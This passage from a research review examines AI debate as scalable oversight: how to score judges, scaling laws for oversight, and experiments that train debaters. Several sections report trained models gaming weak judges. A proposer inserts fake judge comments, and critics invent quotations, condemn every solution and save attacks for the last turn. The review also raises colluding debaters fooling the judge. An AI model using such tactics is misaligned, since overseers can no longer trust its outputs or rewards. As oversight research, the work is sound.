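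The unaided judge must also do the same task as the judge of the debate. If the judge grades a proposed solution, the baseline should be its accuracy at grading without hearing any arguments, not its accuracy at solving the problem from scratch. Gemini 3 Flash grades 75.8% of the proposed puzzle solutions correctly on its own and 91.7% after a debate, a gain of 16 points. Comparing the 91.7% with the 12.5% of puzzles it solves from scratch would overstate the gain as 79 points.

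It is less clear how to make the comparison fair in other respects. As Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out, protocols give the judge different amounts of information and intelligence, and nobody knows exactly how to adjust for that. A partial remedy is to give the unaided judge as much computing time as the whole debate used, for example by letting it answer several times and take a majority vote.

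*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses each judge's own first answer as the baseline. This rules out that the people who read debates knew more than a separate control group. But answering twice also gives judges a second chance to think. A group that reads something irrelevant between its two answers would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra thinking.

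### When most of the proposed answers are right

Accuracy is a reasonable score when the experimenter assigns sides at random, because a judge who always agrees with the first speaker gets 50%. It becomes misleading when a capable model proposes its own answers, since most of them will be right. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and two judges grade them.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
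|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who accepts everything | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Judge who checks | 800 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 88% | 0.75 |

The second judge catches four fifths of the mistakes and still has the lower accuracy. Macro-F1 reverses the order because the scores for right and wrong answers count equally. For the judge who checks, the scores are

2 × 800 / (2 × 800 + 20 + 100) = 0.93 for right answers, and

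2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 100 + 20) = 0.57 for wrong ones.

The judge who accepts everything scores 0.95 and 0.

Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the second judge made mistakes at the same rates as before, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.84. Equally good judges can thus get different scores in different experiments, which makes the scores hard to compare. Publishing the two error rates as well is safer and lets readers decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

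*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. In the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, judges accepted between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with debate than with a consultant, and rejected right answers about as often.

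### How much better does it pay to tell the truth?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think experimenters should score the AI's incentive to tell the truth instead of the judge's accuracy. They propose taking the reward the AI gets for telling the truth and subtracting the reward it would get for lying. To show the problem with scoring accuracy, they imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are honest enough that OpenTrust would beat most protocols on accuracy, although it involves no oversight.

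Their agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1, which is zero, because lying pays as well as telling the truth.

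The two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add up to 1. They do when identical debaters speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we count as the AI under test. So for this kind of debate, the new score measures the same thing as the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the two measure different things for consultancy, and that this made earlier comparisons of debate and consultancy incorrect.

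That criticism depends on the logarithm. To avoid infinite values, their experiments use a version based on Brier scores, and the formula they give for it simplifies to

2 × (p(true) − p(false)).

If a consultant argues for each answer once, the judge's average probability for the truth is a = (p(true) + 1 − p(false))/2, so the Brier version equals 4a − 2. It therefore ranks protocols in the same order as a, which is close to what earlier experiments measured. The logarithmic version can rank them differently. The consultant in the example leaves the judge with an average probability of 0.6 for the truth. A debate with the same average has the same Brier-based difference, 0.4, but its logarithmic difference is 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the consultancy.

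The new score's main advantage is that it also covers protocols in which the AI chooses its side, without assuming how often the AI will choose to lie. It also covers the unaided judge, where an AI that earns points for agreeing with what the judge already believes has a reason to tell the truth only if the judge is already right.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The advisers and debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The two Claude models argued with and without a calculator, which the judge didn't have. The table gives the results and the simplified formula's implied average probability for the truth.

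| Protocol | Agent score difference | Implied average probability for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate scored highest, but its lead over the unaided judge is small, and so is the sample. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument with no questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning an adviser makes a judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while the models that gave a single argument got the debaters' instructions and so were told to expect an opponent. An experimenter would need to repeat the comparison with identical instructions to know whether the questions caused consultancy's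 lower score.

The calculator was meant to create a new kind of gap by giving the debaters a tool that the judge lacks. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the wrong answers, was told to prefer conceptual mistakes to arithmetical ones because the debaters would have calculators. A calculator can't show whether a problem calls for adding or multiplying, so it probably affected the disputes very little. Disputes about a program's output would be a better test if the debaters could run the program and the judge couldn't.

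They also report that lying became relatively less rewarding in debate as the debaters became more capable. They measure capability by the score an agent can expect if it tends to choose the more rewarding side. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, this expected score and the agent score difference both depend only on the judge's probability for the truth, and both rise as that probability goes from 50% to 100%. The trend is therefore partly built into the definitions. Khan and colleagues used ratings from matches against other debaters, which avoid most of this problem.

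An average can also look good even when lying wins on some questions. If honesty is well rewarded on 95 questions and lying wins on five, training will teach the model to lie on those five. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases, since one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Measuring the gap between judge and debaters

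Most debate experiments test only a handful of judges, so they can't show how quickly oversight gets worse as the debaters become more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests many combinations of models. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the systems it oversees.

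They compare these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they use its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect skill at any game to follow a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play at all, so its rating in the game is flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises in a straight line:

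E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁).

Above g₂ the curve is flat again, because a model that already plays perfectly can't improve. The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. The paper uses simpler versions of the curve when the data don't justify all three parts.

For debate, Engels and colleagues used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four collections. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting wrong answers accepted. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results, while on BoolQ ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ability to have no effect, since a stronger model argues better for both the right and the wrong answer.

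So the size of the gap isn't enough to predict how well oversight will work. A gap of 200 points can come from a weaker judge or from stronger debaters, and in these results only a weaker judge made oversight much worse. Human supervisors' ability stays roughly fixed, so their gap grows because the debaters improve. It would be good news for debate if oversight worked equally well as debaters got stronger, although Khan and colleagues found a better result on QuALITY, where stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

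Engels and colleagues also calculate the odds of success for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and α is 1 for both roles. Direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them in general ability, each overseer faces an opponent rated only 50 points higher in the game and succeeds 43% of the time, so both stages succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, all of them succeed 16% of the time.

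They then apply this calculation to their fitted lines. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate with the best number of stages is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for stopping an AI's escape in a simulation. The rates generally fall as the gap widens.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate has the highest rate of the four games, but this is a poor reason to prefer it. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a player who acts at random hardly ever wins the other games. Engels and colleagues explain that this is why debate's curve levels off near 50%, a level it has almost reached at 400 points.

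### Beyond the measured range

The models that debated had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the widest testable gap was 274 points. Engels and colleagues predict the success rate at 400 points by extending straight lines, which they assume never flatten out, although under their own theory the lines eventually will. The estimate is too optimistic if judges reach their plateau first, and too pessimistic if debaters run out of ways to mislead a judge first. The fit within the measured range doesn't show which will happen.

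The small sample adds to the uncertainty, because all the ratings for a collection come from the same 20 questions and a few unusual ones could tilt the line. Engels and colleagues also created their deceivers by instructing ordinary models to deceive. A model that had learned through training to mislead judges might fall on a different line.

General ability is only a rough guide to the gap on a particular task. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used leaderboards to choose its model judges, and some of those judges could answer about 85% of its questions alone.

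A straight-line fit is easier to trust if it has correctly predicted results that weren't used to fit it. An experimenter could fit the line to the weaker half of the models, publish the predicted accuracy for the strongest debaters, and only then run those debates. Models released since Engels and colleagues finished their experiments in April 2025 allow this test over a much wider range of capability. The most relevant version would keep the same judges throughout and change only the debaters.

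A run of successful predictions would support only a prediction about slightly stronger debaters, unless there were also a reason to think that debates would keep working in the same way. For example, if judges do well because software confirms every quote, the result should hold for stronger debaters as long as they can't alter the text and the quotes remain easy to understand. But if the reason is that debaters haven't yet discovered which false arguments reliably persuade people, the trend could end as soon as they do.

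## Debaters trained to win

Training gives debaters their best opportunity to discover which false arguments persuade a judge. Debate theory is about debaters that have learned from winning or losing, but in most experiments researchers only prompted models to argue.

### What prompting leaves out

Irving and colleagues hope that both agents are honest at every equilibrium, that ordinary training methods can get close to one, and that training then stays there. But they note that training might not stay there, because agents that have learned to be honest could forget how to answer lies they no longer meet, and then lose to the next debater that lies. Debates between prompted models can't test this, because the debates don't change the models.

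Prompted debaters are also unusually honest, because developers tune them to be truthful, and they often concede when assigned a wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to keep to a single line of argument, out of concern that the debaters would otherwise drift towards stating the same position in different words.

Honesty tuning is therefore a confound, a possible cause of good results other than the protocol itself. Suppose the liar concedes in 30% of debates and the judge is right in 60% of the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is

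0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72.

If training teaches the liar never to concede, accuracy falls to 60%, although neither the judge nor the questions have changed.

Best-of-N sampling, the method Khan and colleagues used to make their debaters more persuasive, is a cheap substitute for the early part of training. It can only find what the model already does now and then. If a trick appears in a share p of the model's arguments, the chance that at least one of N samples contains it is

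1 − (1 − p)^N.

In a set of 16 sampled arguments, a trick that the model uses 10% of the time has an 81% chance of appearing at least once, but one that it uses once in a thousand arguments has only a 1.6% chance. Reinforcement learning can make the rare trick slightly more common each time it wins. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) add in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that an experiment without sampling or training shows at most which direction a model will first move in. When Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, best-of-N sampling made the trained models even more persuasive, so each method could find improvements that the other had missed.

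Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, used up to 20 samples per answer on ten programming questions. As they selected more strongly for solutions that the judge liked, the model won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the critic's best arguments produced no statistically significant gain. This is weak evidence because there were only ten questions, but it suggests that sampling can reveal the beginnings of judge hacking.

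### Games whose best play can be computed

Simple games avoid both problems, because a computer can search for the best moves and has no tendency to be honest. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, and used it as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image and each named a digit, one of them correctly. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

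The debaters didn't need training because a search program tried 10,000 continuations against the actual judge before each move. The liar could try all nine wrong digits in separate games and won if the judge accepted any of them.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, answers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

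Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to an answer in advance. A liar that could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels suggested was much harder to beat. The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater could not point to a black area where an 8 would have had a line. This rule created a systematic error that a trained liar would have learned to exploit.

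The comparison with random pixels shows that chosen evidence can help, but not that a second debater is necessary. A rerun in 2026 added a consultant, who named a class and revealed all the evidence alone. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. They used digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, along with an altered version of each collection on which a simple linear classifier could do no better than guess. With the judge fixed, a computer calculated the exact best play for every image. The table shows how often the consultant or first debater named the right class. The second column gives the accuracy of the judge alone when its predictions are averaged over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

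| Images | Judge's average opinion | Consultancy | Debate, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six collections, but it barely beat the judge's average opinion, which requires no debaters. The consultant did badly because it searched for the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge. To test this, the experimenters weakened the players by making them choose at random among their better moves. Weaker consultants named the right class more often, while debaters of every strength did about equally well. The opponent in a debate seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first player away from the sets of cells that fooled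 the judge.

The experimenters then trained new judges on the evidence that each protocol produced, and told them which class the first player had named. Every protocol had the same budget of 1,296 options to evaluate per image. Debate's advantage disappeared. On the digits, the consultant was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% to 94.1% for two-turn debates and 88% to 89% for four-turn debates. The judges had learned to believe the first player's claim unless the cells showed it was false. The equal budget may have favoured the consultant, which could compare 1,296 complete sets of cells, while a debater in a four-turn game considered only six cells at each turn.

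Researchers disagree about whether to train the judge. Irving and colleagues kept theirs fixed because training a judge requires the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them. The 2026 experimenters trained theirs because the theory assumes a judge with limited ability but no exploitable quirks. Training the judge gives a better test of the theoretical mechanism, though a fixed judge is closer to a person. In these games, debate protected the judge when it was flawed but made little difference when it was already good.

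In one version of the rerun, the judge saw only the cells, and the second debater could name the same class as the first. The two often agreed, so neither had a reason to reveal informative cells. The judge's accuracy on digits fell to about 58%, slightly below its 60.6% with random cells. The experimenters suggest letting the second debater name a class only after all the evidence has been revealed.

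Image games leave out most of what makes real debates difficult. The pixels shown to the judge are always accurate, and the judge never has to follow an argument. Four random cells also reveal a lot about an image, while a few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The 2026 experimenters let players attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a minimal form of argument, but the players mostly used it to repeat the class they had already named, and accuracy hardly changed.

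### Training on hidden stories

In 2023 experiments at Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's preference for its answer over the other one. The judge trained alongside the debaters, using the answer key. After 50 steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

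Most of this improvement came from the judge. The debaters became more persuasive, but this did not clearly make any given version of the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time might be too weak to show this effect. Relying on an answer key is also a problem, so he proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task to test whether the judge's skill carries over to questions without a key.

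Arnesen, Rein and Michael found the missing effect a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts. At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's final confidence in the debater's answer became the speech's reward. If the two speeches earned r₀ and r₁, training pushed the model to prefer the first with probability

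1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

For rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, this is about 80%. A small difference between speeches therefore has a small effect, whereas the usual version of this method records only which speech was better.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The debaters never saw the answer key. Training a consultant the same way also made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

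To find out where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy. In one, the judge read a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the experimenters averaged the verdicts. In the other, the judge read both cases together, though neither consultant had seen the other's.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
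| Two consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate came from the judge hearing both cases. At most two came from the debaters' replies and their training against an opponent combined. Refutation seems to have made very little difference here, even though it is central to the theory of debate.

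Training with an opponent changed what the models learned. The debaters ended up quoting about twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, it agreed almost perfectly with the original judge about which debaters were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against.

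Both experiments assigned the answers and measured the judge's accuracy. They couldn't show whether training improved the model's own answers, because the model never chose one.

### When the critic learned to attack everything

Wells and colleagues let one debater, the proposer, choose its own solution to a competition mathematics problem. A critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether it was valid. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's opinion without a critic, and another directly on the answer key.

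All the proposers improved on problems outside the training set. With the weak judge, those that faced a critic ended up between the two comparison runs, as the researchers had hoped. With Qwen as judge, the runs differed little, because Qwen could recognise right answers almost perfectly from the start.

In the longer version of the debate, however, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, often claiming that it was not a complete proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and then attack the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

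It may seem odd that proposers kept improving under such a judge. Training depends on how much better a right answer does than a wrong one, so a judge can be harsh and still teach. Suppose 80% of solutions are right. At first the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. Later it accepts 30% and 5%. Its accuracy falls from

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.43,

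but a right solution's advantage over a wrong one only shrinks from 30 percentage points to 25. The danger is that the critic might become so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, at which point the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

Wells and colleagues call their results signs of life. Each curve comes from a single run, and they put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer without a critic. They also limited each speech and each piece of private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is roughly a short word). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* criticises this limit as an artificial handicap for a model that could already solve most of the problems. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to reason in less space. A 100-step run is affordable at about $250, but running four conditions three times each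 would cost about $3,000.

### Debate as protection against reward hacking

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes a similar experiment with more capable models and harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person rates the outputs. Reward hacking means earning higher ratings without doing the task better.

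The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to debate and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below the judge's level but soon passed it. The team compared four kinds of training.

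- **No critic:** the proposer writes a solution and the judge rates it.
- **Critic:** the judge also reads a critique of the solution.
- **Critic and rebuttal:** the proposer answers the critique before the judge decides.
- **Answer key:** the proposer's reward depends on whether its final answer is right, which gives a rough upper limit.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's score was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the proposer, for example, the proposer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles. The critic could reason privately at length, but the judge saw only its critique, which was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.

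To measure how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right solutions accepted, TN the number of wrong ones rejected, FP the number of wrong ones accepted, and FN the number of right ones rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. A judge who accepts 800 of 900 right solutions and rejects 80 of 100 wrong ones scores 0.54. The team counted a falling MCC as evidence of hacking.

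Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy on new problems rose and then declined. With a critic, reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak, which was close to the peak reached without a critic.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% |
| Critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

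Debate recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two, or 45%. That share is imprecise because only one run used the answer key. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the bottom of the reported uncertainty range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The team also warns that its statistics overstate how certain it is that debate's peak is higher, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

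The lasting plateau matters more than the two-point difference because finding the best moment to stop training requires an answer key. A developer without one might train past the peak and end up with a much worse model, without seeing any sign of a problem in the reward.

The proposer without a critic learned crude tricks. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and it declared problems flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained fake comments. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a real critic, the proposer didn't learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

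The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. It found some steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the questions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Debate's success also depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about the paper. The researchers expect hacking unless something restricts the players. But a 150-word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

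They are not very troubled by the critic's dishonesty, because after training the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. A critic that lies is acceptable if its attacks make that answer better. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is a reasonable defence of the training signal, but it means giving up the hope that both debaters will be honest at equilibrium.

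It's also unclear how close the debaters came to an equilibrium. The team had each debater play against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer showed no clear improvement after about 40% of training and the critic none after about 25%, and there was no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This shows stability, but the debaters could both have missed a much better strategy.

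### A weaker judge and an extra round

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, so it seems to help when the judge has to rely on the debate.

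In the debates with the handicapped judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read, and the proposer's first answer improved.

A different experiment suggests that critics use such tactics because they have trouble convincing the judge even when they can recognise the truth. The team used the answer key to train a critic to say whether solutions were right, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too random for the critic to learn from.

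### The differences that the researchers list

The researchers expect future developers to use one generation of models to judge the next, and think their experiment resembles that situation. They are more cautious about comparing it to people overseeing superhuman systems.

- Competition mathematics has definite answers. On questions of value or taste, the judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.
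- The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that, so it might have to solve the problem itself, which is what debate was supposed to spare it.
- The judge and the debaters had similar architectures and training data, unlike people and a superhuman system.
- The only misaligned debaters were ones that the team had instructed to mislead. Training largely overrode the instruction, and proposers told to give wrong answers soon learned to solve the problems. The team calls this a mild test because a model may hold on to a learned goal more firmly than to an instruction.

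The team's post adds that, according to the theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two models that were already misaligned could agree to fool the judge instead. The researchers assume they are starting with models that don't do this.

### Does a good task stay good under training?

Results from prompted critics don't reliably predict how trained critics will behave. In the prompted experiments on code and puzzles by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with a correct solution and usually did, which made its opinion useful to the judge. In both mathematics experiments, critics were rewarded more for objecting, and they learned to object whether or not they had found a mistake. DeepMind instructed some of its critics to confirm correct solutions and others to give the strongest evidence against every solution, but both groups behaved alike after training.

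An experimenter might try to preserve the honest critic by letting both sides win when they agree, or by keeping the critic fixed instead of training it. DeepMind's preliminary runs with draws or a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. But Wells and colleagues mention unpublished results in a similar setting that suggest a fixed critic may outperform a trained one. If a fixed critic is enough, the benefit comes from having criticism rather than from the competition that the theory relies on.

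Prompted debaters can also make a task look worse than it is. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that extra rounds made little difference to prompted debates. But a rebuttal did help DeepMind's handicapped judge during training. A critic may add little to a judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions and become useful only once the proposer starts producing deceptive ones.

The kind of objection that a task allows probably affects which results from prompted debaters still hold after training. A critic can call any solution incomplete, and the judge has no quick way to check. But in the hidden-text experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, training made debaters quote more, perhaps because real quotes were the easiest way to win. Training might have a similarly good effect on code critics if they had to support every objection with a test input that the judge could run. None of these training experiments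 tried that, so it would be a good next task. The first thing to measure would be how often the critic objects to correct programs before and after training.

### Which tasks reveal judge hacking?

A debater's reward rises both when it does better work and when it hacks the judge, so the reward can't be used to detect hacking. The experimenter needs an answer key that isn't used in training. Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about stories have answer keys, and so does code if its tests are reliable. Research plans and essays have no answer key, so hacking is hardest to detect on the tasks where developers most want to use debate.

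Even with an answer key, one measure isn't enough to detect hacking of the judge. Wells and colleagues would have missed it if they had looked only at the proposer's accuracy, which was still rising. A proposer that hacks the judge makes it accept more wrong answers, while a critic that hacks it makes it reject more right ones, so experimenters should track both error rates throughout training. The best tasks would also have the flaws marked, as in FindTheFlaws.

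Without an answer key, some signs can still suggest that a debater is misleading the judge. DeepMind's judge wrote shorter explanations as the proposer learned to fool it, and a critic that never concedes is unlikely to be honest about every solution. Comparing two judges, as Arnesen and colleagues did, is more systematic, since a debater that persuades only the judge it trained with has probably learned that judge's quirks. But two judges may share a weakness, such as a preference for long or emphatic arguments. A stronger model used in place of an answer key, as DeepMind suggests, may share that weakness too.

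A developer could also mix some questions with known answers into the training tasks and reserve the answers for monitoring. One of DeepMind's results suggests this might work. When a model was trained on only a fifth of the problems, its skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. The researchers think this is because a judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on many questions. If so, a trick learned on an essay might also appear on a mathematics problem, where the answer key would expose it, unless the model had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart.
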